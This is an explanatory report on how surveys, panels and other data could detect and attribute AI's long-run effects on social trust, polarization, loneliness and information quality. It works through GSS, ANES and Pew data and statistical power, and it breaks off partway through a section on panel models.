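# Measuring AI's Long-Run Effects on Trust, Beliefs and Social Connection

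## What might change, and when data could show it

Conversational AI systems, which answer questions and write text on request, came into general use after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. More than a billion people now use them for work, schoolwork, news and advice, and some use them for company. Many people worry that such widespread use will leave societies less trusting, more divided, lonelier and worse informed. People also hope for the opposite effects, since a chatbot might give an isolated person something to talk to, or correct a false belief that no newspaper would have addressed.

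To measure AI's long-run effects, researchers need data series that began before AI use became common and continue in the same form afterwards. Hardly anyone set up such a series with AI in mind, so most of the evidence will have to come from existing national surveys, public records and company data collected for other reasons. How much researchers can learn from these sources depends on what they measure, how often, and for how many people.

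### Four outcomes and their standard measures

Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. It is separate from trust in institutions, such as courts or newspapers, and from trust in AI. The best-known American measure comes from the General Social Survey, which began in 1972. The current version of the question, *trustnv*, gives respondents two answers to choose from: either most people can be trusted, or "you can't be too careful" with them. Telephone respondents can also volunteer "depends", but web respondents cannot. If more respondents move from telephone to web, the percentage who say most people can be trusted could shift without anyone's trust having changed.

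Polarization can be affective or about beliefs, and the two can change separately. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other side. Belief polarization is the spreading apart of groups' opinions on issues or facts. To measure affective polarization, researchers mostly use a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate people and groups from 0 to 100 degrees, with anything above 50 counting as warm. The American National Election Studies' *2024 Household Questionnaire* (2024) includes the question "How would you rate the Democratic Party?" and the same question about the Republican Party. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. No single question like this measures belief polarization, so researchers compare different groups' answers to questions on particular issues. AI could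 plausibly affect the two kinds of polarization differently. If supporters of both parties get their facts from the same few chatbots, their beliefs might converge while their dislike of the other side stays the same.

Loneliness is the felt shortfall between the social contact a person has and the contact that person wants. It is not the same as being alone, which an observer could count in hours. In ONS's *Measuring loneliness* (2018), Britain's Office for National Statistics recommends three indirect questions and a direct one. The first indirect question is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?", and the other two concern feeling "left out" and "isolated from others". Respondents choose between "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often". Researchers usually score these answers 1, 2 and 3 and add them up, as in *The social readjustment rating scale*, so that a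 person's total runs from 3 to 9. The direct question is simply "How often do you feel lonely?" It comes last for a reason: when the ONS put it first in tests, the results came out differently. (Many publications call the three questions the UCLA scale. The ONS corrected this in August 2025, since Hughes and colleagues derived them in 2004 from a longer University of California scale.)

Information quality means the accuracy, sourcing and variety of the information people see and rely on. Unlike the other outcomes, it has to be measured by checking the information itself, because asking people how good their information is would mostly show how good they think it is. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. One question was "How factually accurate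 is this response?", and the journalists could answer no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Faulty sourcing was the most common (31%), ahead of inaccuracy (20%).

Those answers date from May and June 2025, and the models behind all four assistants have changed since, so the 45% is now mainly useful as a baseline. It also describes answers to journalists' questions, which may be very different from the answers ordinary users get to their own questions and then believe. Website ratings have a similar limitation. NewsGuard's *FAQ* describes how news sites are scored from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, but a researcher also needs to know who reads each site, and how much, to assess the quality of what people rely on.

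### Kinds of data

A repeated cross-section is a survey that puts the same questions to a new sample each time. The General Social Survey is one, and its *Changes in Question Wording, Response Categories, and Format* sets out the staff's policy of trying to repeat questions exactly. Such a survey can show that the average American has become less trusting, but not which people changed their minds, because it isn't designed to interview the same person twice.

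A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare each person's answers with their earlier ones and see whether those who took up AI changed more than those who did not. However, early adopters differ from other people in many other ways, and the members who drop out of a panel over the years are not a random subset.

Administrative records are data that public bodies collect in the course of their work, such as court filings or hospital admissions. They often cover every case and include exact dates. But they count events, and a person can become much lonelier or more suspicious without causing an event that would be recorded. Platform data are companies' records of what people do on their services. They come closest to measuring exposure, meaning how much and in what way a person is in contact with AI, and companies can examine them by the day or hour. But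 they seldom include any measure of trust or loneliness, and outsiders rarely get to see them.

These sources also differ in how often they measure the outcome. The General Social Survey included its current trust question in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Its results would look the same whether trust had dropped sharply in early 2023 or slipped a little every month until 2024.

### How fast AI use spread

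Researchers have to compare any data series on trust or loneliness with the spread of AI. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the only sharp date, and adoption was gradual after that. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users across its products by 29 September 2026. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Even among adults without a job, 49% were weekly users. Rainie and Anderson surveyed 1,505 adults for Elon University between 14 and 18 May 2026.

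Weekly use is a crude measure of exposure because it groups someone who asked for one recipe with someone who talks to a chatbot every night. In the Elon survey, 77% of users used chatbots for informal learning, but only 31% used them for news and 24% to rehearse difficult personal encounters. So AI could have directly changed the news diet of far fewer than 65% of adults. But people who have never opened a chatbot still read text that AI wrote and may hear of AI scams. If this makes them warier of strangers, a comparison of users with non-users will miss it.

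Rainie and Anderson also found that 69% of adults expect AI to weaken the bonds between people. This measures what people expect, so it doesn't show whether any bonds have weakened.

### Detection and attribution

If a survey found that the share of Americans who trust most people was five points lower in 2026 than in 2022, researchers would first need to check whether trust had fallen or the survey had happened to reach a less trusting sample. If trust had fallen, they would need different evidence to tell whether AI was the cause.

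Climate scientists have long separated the question of whether something has changed from the question of why. Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues (2010), in *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution*, define detection as showing that something has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without explaining why. They count a change as detected if it would be unlikely to arise from the system's internal variation, and suggest a probability below 10%. Attribution then involves estimating how much each of several causes contributed, and with what confidence.

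Their example of forest fires in Canada shows what the further step involves. The area burnt had grown, and a statistical analysis linked the growth to human-caused warming. Better reporting was an unlikely explanation, because most of the rise came after satellite monitoring began. Careless campers were also an unlikely cause, since lightning accounts for about 85% of the area burnt. Firefighting had increased over the period, which on its own should have reduced the burnt area. Someone who wanted to attribute a fall in trust to AI would likewise have to consider prices, elections, the aftermath of the pandemic and changes in how the survey reaches people. Climate scientists' best tool is a model that can simulate how temperatures would have moved with and without human emissions, and nobody has a comparable model of trust.

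Many of the feared effects would also happen in several steps. For example, AI companions might cut the time people spend with friends, which might make them lonelier. Hegerl and colleagues advise giving each step its own level of confidence, and warn that confidence in the whole chain will usually be no higher than confidence in the least certain step.

The national average for loneliness could also stay flat even if a good experiment proved that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier, because heavy users may be few or something else may be making everyone less lonely. Attributing changes to AI may well be harder than detecting them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users encounter AI alongside many other personal, social and environmental influences. It adds that panels and repeated diaries, the established ways of following people over time, are hard to scale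 up.

### Four questions from a Carnegie workshop

The most direct attempt to set out what a measurement of AI's effects would need comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. It brought together sixteen investigators and researchers, and Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, drew four questions from the discussion:

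- How can a study reliably tell that AI was used?
- What is the baseline, the state of affairs before AI, against which to measure change?
- Is the system under study controlled, with few inputs and good records, or sprawling?
- What else influences the system, and how can the study allow for it?

A review before the workshop covered 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Just over a third expressed concern that AI would undermine democratic decision-making, and a little more than a fifth that it would lower trust in institutions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off lab studies on narrow topics, such as whether people could tell AI content from human work or whether seeing AI content affected their memory, so none could have shown a change in a society over several years. As *Alignment Myopia in Generative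 AI* notes, researchers in several fields have since begun to measure effects over longer periods, but there are almost no such measurements from the years when AI use took off.

Workshop participants mostly took detecting AI use to mean detecting AI-made content, which was essential in six of the seven scenarios they worked through. That suits a study of fake evidence or fake articles. For a study of loneliness, who wrote a given text matters much less than whether a person spends their evenings talking to a chatbot. To find that out, researchers have to ask the person, who may not remember, or the company that runs the chatbot, which raises privacy problems.

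Baselines are better for trust, polarization and loneliness than for most of the harms the workshop discussed, because survey researchers were already measuring all three before 2022. But Lai and colleagues argue that a baseline for an attitude should record both how common the attitude is and what sources it rests on, so that researchers can track changes in both. Standard surveys record how common an attitude is but little about its sources.

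Hospitals and courts are relatively controlled systems, and a hospital that uses AI to take notes can log that it did so. Trust, polarization, loneliness and information quality mostly involve whole societies, which are much less controlled. Measuring them is not hopeless, but many other things influence them, and no single dataset will cover all of those influences.

### How large a change has to be

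The theory of detecting change, at least, is reasonably exact. A survey's result varies slightly depending on which people it happens to reach, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For the average of a simple random sample of $n$ people, it is the standard deviation (SD, the usual spread of the measure across people) divided by $\sqrt{n}$. For a share $p$ of respondents, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

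Real surveys are rarely simple random samples. Interviewers often work through clusters of neighbouring households, whose members resemble each other, and analysts give some respondents more weight than others. Both practices can make estimates less precise. *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* (Zipf and Valliant, 2025) defines the design effect as the variance (the squared standard error) of an estimate under the actual design, divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size. With a design effect of 1.25, 1,000 interviews give only as much precision as 800 from a simple random sample. Design effects of 2 are quite common, according to ReStore, a British archive of research-methods material. They also vary between questions in the same survey. In a US health survey from 2017–2018, one formula gave a design effect of 0.73 for average height and 6.8 for average body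 mass index.

The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that would have a stated probability, here 80%, of appearing statistically significant in a dataset. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, set out the logic for trials of social programmes. By the usual 5% standard, an estimated change is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time, because about half of the estimates would fall below the threshold. To be detected 80% of the time, the true change has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. (*Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, from the American research organisation MDRC, gives 2.83.) Bloom preferred a one-sided test, with a multiple of 2.49, for programmes meant to push an outcome in one direction. AI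 could make people more or less lonely, so the two-sided figure is the right one here.

For two rounds of a survey with $n$ different people in each, the standard error of the difference is larger than that of either round by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. This gives the general formula:

$$\text{minimum detectable change} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{design effect}}{n}}$$

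If a survey interviews 5,000 people before AI and another 5,000 afterwards, with a design effect of 2, each round has the precision of a simple random sample of 2,500. In a country where half the population trusts most people, the standard error is one percentage point per round and about 1.4 points for the difference, so the minimum detectable change is 4 points, or 0.08 SD. Halving that would require four times as many interviews. A panel can detect smaller changes for the same money because it interviews the same people in both rounds, so each person serves as their own comparison. If their answers in the two rounds correlate at 0.5, and all else is equal, the minimum detectable change falls from 4 points to about 2.8.

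An estimated change smaller than 4 points can still be statistically significant. In the example, any estimate above roughly 2.8 points would be, and MDRC warns against treating the minimum detectable change as a cut-off. The more tempting mistake is to read "no significant change" as "no change", even though a true fall of 2 points would usually go undetected. The formula also accounts only for sampling error, not for the effects of a new questionnaire or changes in trust that would have happened anyway.

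Adoption rates make AI's effect on national trust harder to detect, especially in surveys that began recently. Suppose that AI affects only people who use it every week, that it affects them at once, and that almost nobody used it before November 2022. With 65% of adults now using it weekly, a 4-point fall in national trust requires a fall of about 6 points among users. A survey that began in early 2025, when 52% of adults were already weekly users, can capture only the effect on the 13% who have started since. Trust among those new users would have to fall by about 31 points to lower the national figure by 4. Later surveys could detect more if the effects build up slowly or reach non-users, but a series that began before 2022 has an advantage that they can't make up for with larger samples.

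## The General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies

The General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) began decades before 2022 and are still running. The GSS is the main source of US data on social trust, and the ANES is the main source on Americans' feelings toward the political parties. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, supports both.

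### How the two surveys work

Both surveys use probability samples. Researchers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so each person has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) uses the two surveys to trace changes in American opinion since the mid-20th century. The response rates below come from that paper, and the number of GSS interviews comes from *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample* (Wells, Sparkman and Bautista, 2026).

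| | GSS | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | 1972 | 1948 |
| Current frequency | Every two years | Every four years, around presidential elections |
| Size in 2024 | 3,309 interviews | 5,079 partisans who rated the other party |
| Response rate, 1976 | 75% | 70% |
| Response rate, 2000 | 70% | 61% |
| Response rate, 2024 | 45% | 33% face to face, 38% on the web |
| Web interviews since | 2021 | 2012 |

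The two surveys calculate response rates slightly differently, so comparing years within one survey is safer than comparing the two surveys. The GSS's 45% response rate for 2024 is weighted. NORC, the research organisation that runs the survey, got 3,309 interviews from a sample of 13,900, which is 24%. It invites many households to answer on the web first and sends interviewers to only a fraction of those that don't reply (about a fifth in 2022), so each household in that fraction represents several others in the weighted rate.

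A low response rate can bias a survey if the people who refuse differ from those who answer, as they sometimes do. Druckman and colleagues note that the ANES missed the 2024 presidential vote by roughly 5.7 points, and that Trump supporters are less likely than others to accept an invitation to a probability survey. Trust is hard to measure this way because a survey invitation is itself a request from a stranger. If AI scams led people to ignore such requests, the GSS could lose the people whose trust had fallen, and its national figure would understate the decline.

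The GSS asks some questions of only part of its sample. NORC divides respondents among three "ballots", or sets of questions, and two of them include *trustnv*, the version of the trust question that does not show "depends" as an answer. NORC is also running an experiment on answers that people once had to volunteer, so some respondents get a different version. In 2024, only 646 of the 3,309 respondents got *trustnv*, according to the GSS's counts.

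The ANES has asked its thermometer questions about the two parties since 1978. Researchers average the gap between the two ratings over everyone who supports a party or leans toward one. This excludes pure independents, so the measure depends on who calls themselves independent.

### Trust since 1972

The share of Americans who told the GSS that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, or about a quarter of a point a year. *Americans’ Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures for the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew asked 36,908 adults the same question between July 2023 and March 2024 and also got 34%.

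Sources disagree on whether trust has fallen since 2018. An unsigned data essay, Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, gives weighted GSS figures of 26% for 2022 and 24.8% for 2024, the lowest in the series. Silver and colleagues instead describe trust as flat or slightly up. Pew's comparison of 34% in 2018 with 34% in 2023–24 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the first figure comes mostly from in-home interviews and the second mostly from web and paper forms. But Pew has also repeated other questions. Asked whether most people can or can't be trusted, 52% said they can in 2018, 53% in March 2020 and 55% in February 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). On a third question, about how much people trust others, about six in ten answered positively in both 2018 and 2025.

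The GSS data for 2024 add to the doubt. Of the 630 people who chose one of the two answers to *trustnv*, 217 (34% before weighting) said that most people can be trusted. The same survey round can therefore yield 25% or 34%. Weighting and the version of the question could both contribute to that gap, which is much larger than any change in trust that AI could plausibly have caused by 2024. On balance, the evidence for a further fall in trust since 2018 is weak.

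Wording matters even more. In Pew Research Center's *Methodology*, 55% trust most people, but about a third do when the alternative answer is "you can't be too careful". Many people evidently think that others are trustworthy but that one should still be careful. The level of trust therefore means little by itself, and researchers can look for changes only between surveys that used identical wording.

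### Feelings about the other party

Affective polarization has risen much faster than trust has fallen. In the ANES, the average gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party has grown by roughly 30 points since 2000. Most of the growth comes from hostility toward the other party, whose average rating fell from 41 degrees in 2000 to 19 in 2024. Druckman and colleagues found increases at nearly every election, with a slight drop in 2016 and no noticeable change in 2024.

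The 2024 result is the only one since ChatGPT's release, and it shows no sign that AI has accelerated the trend. It doesn't rule out an effect, because polarization might have fallen without AI, and many Americans had used chatbots for a year or less by then.

The GSS also has data on one form of belief polarization, the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' confidence in various institutions. In the 1970s, they clearly differed only over major companies and organized labour. Democrats now have more confidence in education, medicine, science, the press and television, and Republicans have more in the military, organized religion and the Supreme Court. Many of these gaps emerged fairly recently, but before most people had heard of large language models.

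### What two rounds can show

The formula for the minimum detectable change gives a first idea of what the GSS could pick up. Suppose that 34% of people are trusting, that 3,000 people answer in each round, and that the design effect is 1.5. Each round then has the precision of a simple random sample of 2,000:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.34 \times 0.66}{2000}} \approx 1.06 \text{ points}$$

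The standard error of the difference between two rounds is 1.5 points, and 2.8 times that is 4.2 points.

The actual number of answers is smaller. Two of the three ballots would contain about 2,200 of the 3,309 respondents from 2024, which raises the minimum detectable change to 4.9 points. At the historical rate of decline, trust would take about 19 years to fall that far. A researcher who used only the *trustnv* answers from 2022 and 2024, to keep the wording identical, could detect only changes of about 9 points or more.

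A larger sample can detect smaller changes. Pew reports a margin of error of 0.8 points for its survey of 36,908 people, which implies the precision of a simple random sample of about 15,000. Two such surveys could detect a change of 1.5 points, about a third of the GSS's 4.9 points, but they would need roughly seventeen times as many answers.

The ANES does better because a rating from 0 to 100 contains more information than a choice between two answers, and because its sample has grown. The spread that Druckman and colleagues report for 2024 implies a standard error of about 0.49 degrees for the average rating of the other party. (Their spreads seem to include the design effect already, because the one for the three-point happiness question is above 2, and an ordinary standard deviation on that scale can't exceed 1.) With two rounds like the one in 2024, the ANES could detect a change of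 about 1.9 degrees. Between 2000 and 2024 the average rating fell by about twice that, 3.6 degrees, per presidential term. But the next main round isn't due until 2028.

### How long a slow drift would take to show

Comparing two rounds wastes the others. If AI wears trust down a little every year, researchers can fit a line through all the readings and test whether it slopes. Environmental scientists have the same problem with ozone and temperature records, and Weatherhead and colleagues (1998), in *Factors Affecting the Detection of Trends*, worked out how many years of data they need. Adapted to surveys, their formula is:

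$$\text{years} \approx \left[ 2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{12}{m}} \times \frac{\sigma}{|\omega|} \times \sqrt{\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}} \right]^{2/3}$$

Here $m$ is the number of surveys a year, $\omega$ is the yearly drift, and $\sigma$ is the typical distance of a reading from the trend line, from both sampling error and real ups and downs. The autocorrelation $\phi$ is the correlation between one reading's deviation from the line and the next one's. If a good economy raises trust this year, it will probably still be raising it next year, so the second reading adds less information than an independent one would. Weatherhead and colleagues wrote the formula for monthly readings, for which the first square root equals 1, and used 3.3 instead of 2.8 to get a 90% chance of detection.

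A longer series adds readings and spreads them over more time, and both make a slope easier to detect. The standard error of the slope therefore shrinks with the number of years to the power of 1.5, and the exponent of two thirds is the reciprocal of 1.5.

A drift of 0.3 points a year, close to the historical decline, would take about 20 years to detect with a survey every year and nearly 22 with a survey every second year. These figures assume that readings typically lie 2 points from the trend line, of which sampling error alone would account for about 1.2, and that the autocorrelation from one year to the next is 0.3. The difference is only about two years because readings two years apart are less correlated, so each adds more information. Without any autocorrelation, the figures would be 16 and 20 years, a difference of four.

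These numbers depend on the assumed noise, which is not known exactly, but the wait is long for any reasonable value. A survey run every two years would need about 10 years to detect even a drift of one point a year, which is more than three times the historical rate.

The calculation also assumes that trust would otherwise stay constant. Measuring AI's effect requires knowing whether trust is falling faster than it would have anyway, which depends on which past trend is extended. Trust would fall 2.6 points over the next decade if the 1972–2018 decline continued, but would not fall if the flat period that Pew has found since 2018 continued. The difference between these forecasts is almost as large as the 3 points that a drift of 0.3 points a year would produce over the decade.

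The GSS changed its measuring instrument in 2021, and such a change can make a trend take longer to detect. Weatherhead and colleagues found that a sudden jump in a series, such as one caused by a new satellite sensor, may lengthen the wait by half or more. If the jump comes midway and its size is unknown, the increase is about 59%, which would turn 22 years into 34.

### The change of interview mode

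Through 2018, NORC conducted most GSS interviews in person. It cancelled the 2020 round because of the pandemic, ran the 2021 round on the web with some telephone interviews, and has mixed web, in-person and telephone interviews since 2022. NORC's *What's New in 2024* recommends that anyone who reports results from 2021, 2022 or 2024 warn readers that changes from earlier years may be due to the new methods. Pew leaves out the 2021 round.

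*Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs* (Wells, Christian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment NORC ran in the 2022 General Social Survey. NORC randomly assigned 3,844 households to be offered an in-person interview first and 11,168 to be offered the web survey first. It then tried the other mode with people who hadn't responded, though with only a fifth of them in the web-first group. Counting only answers given in the first mode offered, NORC found that 30% of the results differed significantly between the two groups, some by more than ten points. After the follow-up, fewer than 4% differed significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance. Both groups reached a response rate of about 50%, but the cost per interview was about 50% higher in the in-person-first group.

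This supports comparisons among the rounds since 2022. It is less informative about comparisons with 2018, because both groups mixed web and in-person answers, whereas interviewers conducted the 2018 survey almost entirely in people's homes.

NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* looks at individual questions, comparing people who answered in different modes after adjusting for characteristics such as age and education. Among 163 items, it found that people on the web expressed less confidence in Congress, education and medicine, and that more of them counted as independents without a leaning toward either party. If lukewarm partisans are the ones who become independents on the web, a switch to web interviews could make the remaining partisans look more polarized. (Druckman and colleagues also checked the long-run trends using only face-to-face interviews, and found the same general pattern.)

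The trust question was not among the 163 items. The best evidence on it comes from Pew, which ran telephone and face-to-face surveys at the same time in Hungary and Poland in 2024. The share who said most people can be trusted was 37% by telephone and 40% face to face in Hungary, and 48% by either method in Poland. In the United States, Pew got 53% from its mostly online panel in March 2020 and 58% by telephone that summer. Some of those five points could reflect a real change during the pandemic's first months. But a mode effect of three to five points would be about as large as the smallest change that two GSS rounds can detect.

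### Why a clear break would not settle the cause

Suppose the 2026 GSS shows trust six points lower than in 2022. The mode change would not be an obvious explanation, since NORC designed the 2024 round to repeat the methods of 2022 and could do the same in 2026. The 2022 round can serve as a baseline because NORC collected nearly all the interviews before ChatGPT's release. But it is the only round under the new design from before AI use spread, so researchers can't tell what trend that design would have recorded without AI.

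In the unweighted *trustnv* counts, 40% of those who chose an answer were trusting in 2021, 34% in 2022 and 34% in 2024. The whole drop came before ChatGPT could have had any influence, while NORC was changing its methods and the country was emerging from the pandemic. If NORC had skipped 2022 as it skipped 2020, researchers would have seen trust fall by six points between the surveys before and after ChatGPT's launch, and could easily have mistaken the drop for an effect of ChatGPT.

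The happiness data call for similar caution. The journalist Derek Thompson's *If America's So Rich, How'd It Get So Sad?* quotes a 2026 paper in which the economist Sam Peltzman used the GSS to show a sudden, unprecedented drop in Americans' happiness after Covid. The drop mostly persisted through 2024. Druckman and colleagues estimate it at 0.16 points on a three-point scale between 2018 and 2024, which they call minor. Survey mode is a less likely explanation here because NORC classed the happiness question among those less sensitive to it. Other possible explanations include the pandemic, prices and anything else that changed in those years. A study that compared only 2018 with 2024 could easily have counted AI among the possible causes.

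The older decline in trust has no agreed cause either. Silver and colleagues discuss political polarization, the internet, changes in news habits, ethnic diversity, inequality, the decline of religion and time spent alone, without claiming that any of them was responsible. All of these factors may still be affecting trust. AI might also affect trust through some of them, for example by changing news habits again, which would make its effect harder to isolate.

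Generational replacement is another explanation for the decline in trust. Silver and colleagues found that each recent birth cohort has been less trusting than the one before. As older, more trusting Americans die and younger ones reach adulthood, the national average falls even if nobody changes their mind. Pew asked the same 4,451 people in 2020 and 2025 whether most people can be trusted, and slightly more gained trust (14%) than lost it (11%), which fits this account.

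Researchers would like to divide changes in trust into effects of age, period (the year of the survey) and cohort (the year of birth). No amount of data lets them do this fully, because the three are tied together:

$$\text{age} - \text{period} + \text{cohort} = 0$$

Suppose trust rises by a fixed amount with each year of age (the age effect), changes by another amount with each calendar year (the period effect), and changes by a third with each later year of birth (the cohort effect). Adding 0.3 points to the age and cohort effects and subtracting 0.3 from the period effect leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether calendar time has no effect on trust or lowers it by 0.3 points a year, with the other two effects adjusted to match. To choose between these explanations, researchers need an assumption from outside the data, such as that people do not become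 more trusting merely by getting older.

The problem affects only steady trends. If people of all ages suddenly became less trusting in 2023, the data would show a break that neither ageing nor generational replacement could explain. But AI's influence may well be gradual, and it may be strongest on people who grow up with it. In the GSS, that would look like another generation less trusting than its parents, which is what the survey has recorded for decades. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 26% of American adults under 30 said most people can be trusted, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. A single survey can't show how much of that gap will close as the younger group ages.

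### More frequent surveys

The Polarization Research Lab, a group of American political scientists, has tracked partisan feeling since September 2022 through weekly surveys of about 1,000 Americans by the polling company YouGov. If answers vary as much as they do in the ANES, researchers could detect a change in ratings of the other party as small as about 4.3 degrees between two single weeks, or about 1.2 degrees between two three-month periods. The tracker can therefore detect smaller changes than the ANES, and in months instead of years. It can also separate the effects of an election campaign from a lasting trend, which the ANES can't easily do because it conducts its main surveys around elections.

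Precise dating would help less with AI, whose use spread gradually, than with a cause that has a precise date, such as an assassination attempt or a court ruling. The tracker also has less than three months of data from before ChatGPT's launch, and those months included the midterm elections.

The main drawback is the sample. YouGov draws on people who have signed up to take surveys, and matches them to the population on selected characteristics. Druckman and colleagues explain that researchers can't know whether they have matched on the right ones, and that such panels are more exposed to bogus respondents, including AI programs. Still, opt-in polls did as well as or better than probability samples at forecasting recent presidential votes. The bias matters less for tracking change if it stays constant, but it won't stay constant if the kind of person who takes online surveys for money changes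 as AI spreads.

Pew's American Trends Panel recruits people at randomly chosen addresses, rather than through open sign-up, and surveys them repeatedly. It ran its 165th survey in March 2025 and its 191st in April 2026, or about two a month. *The American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that 3,592 of the 3,775 people invited to the April 2026 survey took part. That is 95%, but the response rate is 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or has since left it. Pew could use the panel to ask every few weeks whether most people can be trusted, but it has asked this in only three of the panel's surveys (2018, 2020 and 2025).

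### More countries

The European Social Survey has interviewed people in 20 to 30 countries about every two years since 2002, usually at least 1,500 people in each of the larger countries. Its trust question uses a scale from 0 ("you can't be too careful") to 10 ("most people can be trusted"). The scale records smaller shifts than a two-answer question, since someone can move from 6 to 5 without becoming distrustful. Silver and colleagues note that many European publics have become more trusting on this scale. NORC included the same question in the 2024 GSS as *trppl*, so researchers can compare American and European answers directly, but only from that year on.

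Comparing countries helps identify the causes of changes in trust because it shows which changes are common to all of them. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025) covers 25 countries. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of people who trust others rose by 13 points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, fell by 6 in France, and did not change in Italy or Australia. ChatGPT and its rivals were available in all five, so if AI has had a large effect on trust everywhere, other influences must have hidden it. A better test would be to check whether trust fell more in countries where people took up AI faster. But Pew's 28,333 interviews outside the United States cover only 24 countries, which is a small sample for such a test, and countries with high AI use also tend to be rich, well educated and already trusting.

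National figures can also change sharply from year to year. The trusting share rose from 41% to 53% in Indonesia between 2024 and 2025, and from 37% to 46% in Hungary. Either could be a real change, but if trust can move that much in a year for unknown reasons, a change of a few points in one country is poor evidence about AI. Adding countries also adds practical problems, because each needs a translation, a sample and a way of reaching people. Pew used telephone interviews in some countries, face-to-face interviews in others and an online panel in Australia. The European Social Survey is moving from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people fill in themselves, so it too will have a break in method just as AI use spreads.

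### Funding and questions about AI

The NSF has awarded NORC $7,998,747 for the GSS from September 2025 to August 2027. According to the award record, NSF's *GSS*, the money covers new content, better methods, links to administrative records and wider use of the data. If the GSS keeps to its two-year schedule, the award spans one round. Dividing the sum by 3,309 interviews gives about $2,400 each, though much of the money will go to work other than interviewing. Druckman and colleagues point out that nobody can recreate such data once a series stops. A gap in 2026 or 2028 would come when researchers most need the data.

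So far, AI appears in the GSS mainly as a research tool. NORC plans to use it in data collection and analysis, and has tested three large language models on sorting respondents' written answers into categories, which people normally do. If models take over that work, researchers tracking the affected questions over time will have to allow for another change of method.

The 2024 round did add questions on "digital societies", which cover internet use and attitudes to technology. In one of them, *intrust*, people rate from 0 to 10 how much they trust those they communicate with online but have never met. Convincing AI impostors would probably damage this kind of trust first. The question has no baseline from before 2022, and when it was first asked, people already had reason to wonder whether an online stranger was human. The same round was the first to include ANES questions in the main GSS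 questionnaire, so researchers can study social trust and political attitudes in the same people.

NORC's summary of the new material lists no question on whether or how much people use AI. Without one, researchers can't compare trust among users and non-users within the GSS. They have to take data on AI use from other surveys and match it to the GSS by age, education or region. These characteristics were also the best predictors of trust before AI arrived.

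## Household panels that follow the same people

Researchers can use household panels, which interview the same households every year or so, to find out whether people who took up AI changed more than people who didn't. Several large panels began well before 2022 and have good records of how lonely or trusting their members were then, but much poorer records of who began to use AI and when.

### Each person as their own baseline

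Suppose chatbot users in a 2026 survey average 5.0 on a loneliness scale that runs from 3 to 9, and non-users average 4.4. Chatbots might have made the users lonelier, or lonelier people might be more likely to use them. If the survey is a panel, researchers can check the same people's scores from 2021. If the two groups averaged 4.6 and 4.2 then, the future users were already lonelier by 0.4 points. Since 2021, the users' average has risen by 0.4 and the non-users' by 0.2, so the estimated effect of chatbots is 0.2 points instead of the full 0.6-point gap in 2026.

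Researchers usually make this comparison with a fixed-effects model:

$$L_{it} = \alpha_i + \tau_t + \beta C_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $L_{it}$ is the loneliness of person $i$ in year $t$, $C_{it}$ is that person's chatbot use, and $X_{it}$ stands for circumstances that the panel records, such as marriage or unemployment. The term $\alpha_i$ is the person's own usual level, $\tau_t$ is whatever affects everyone equally in a given year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The aim is to estimate $\beta$. With two waves, researchers can subtract the first from the second:

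$$\Delta L_i = \Delta\tau + \beta\,\Delta C_i + \gamma\,\Delta X_i + \Delta\varepsilon_i$$

The estimate no longer depends on the person's usual level. Shyness, an unhappy childhood or a habit of giving gloomy answers can't bias the estimate as long as its influence stays constant, even if nobody measured it. A national event such as the end of lockdowns can't bias the estimate either, provided the event affected users and non-users equally.

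Changing circumstances are harder to deal with. If someone's partner leaves in March and they start talking to a chatbot in April, some of the breakup's effect may end up in $\beta$. Researchers can include breakups in $X_{it}$, but probably not a friendship that slowly faded. The model also can't rule out reverse causation, since growing lonelier may be why the person opened the chatbot. An outside cause of adoption would help, like the spread of broadband, which researchers have combined with a British household panel. Older waves provide a partial check. If future users were already growing lonelier faster than other people before 2022, some of the 0.2 points is probably that trend continuing.

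Like any comparison of users with non-users, the model also misses effects that AI has equally on both groups. $\tau_t$ includes these effects, along with those of inflation and elections.

### Which came first

A cross-lagged model uses the order of events to look at both directions at once:

$$L_{i,t+1} = a L_{it} + b\, C_{it} + e_{i,t+1}$$
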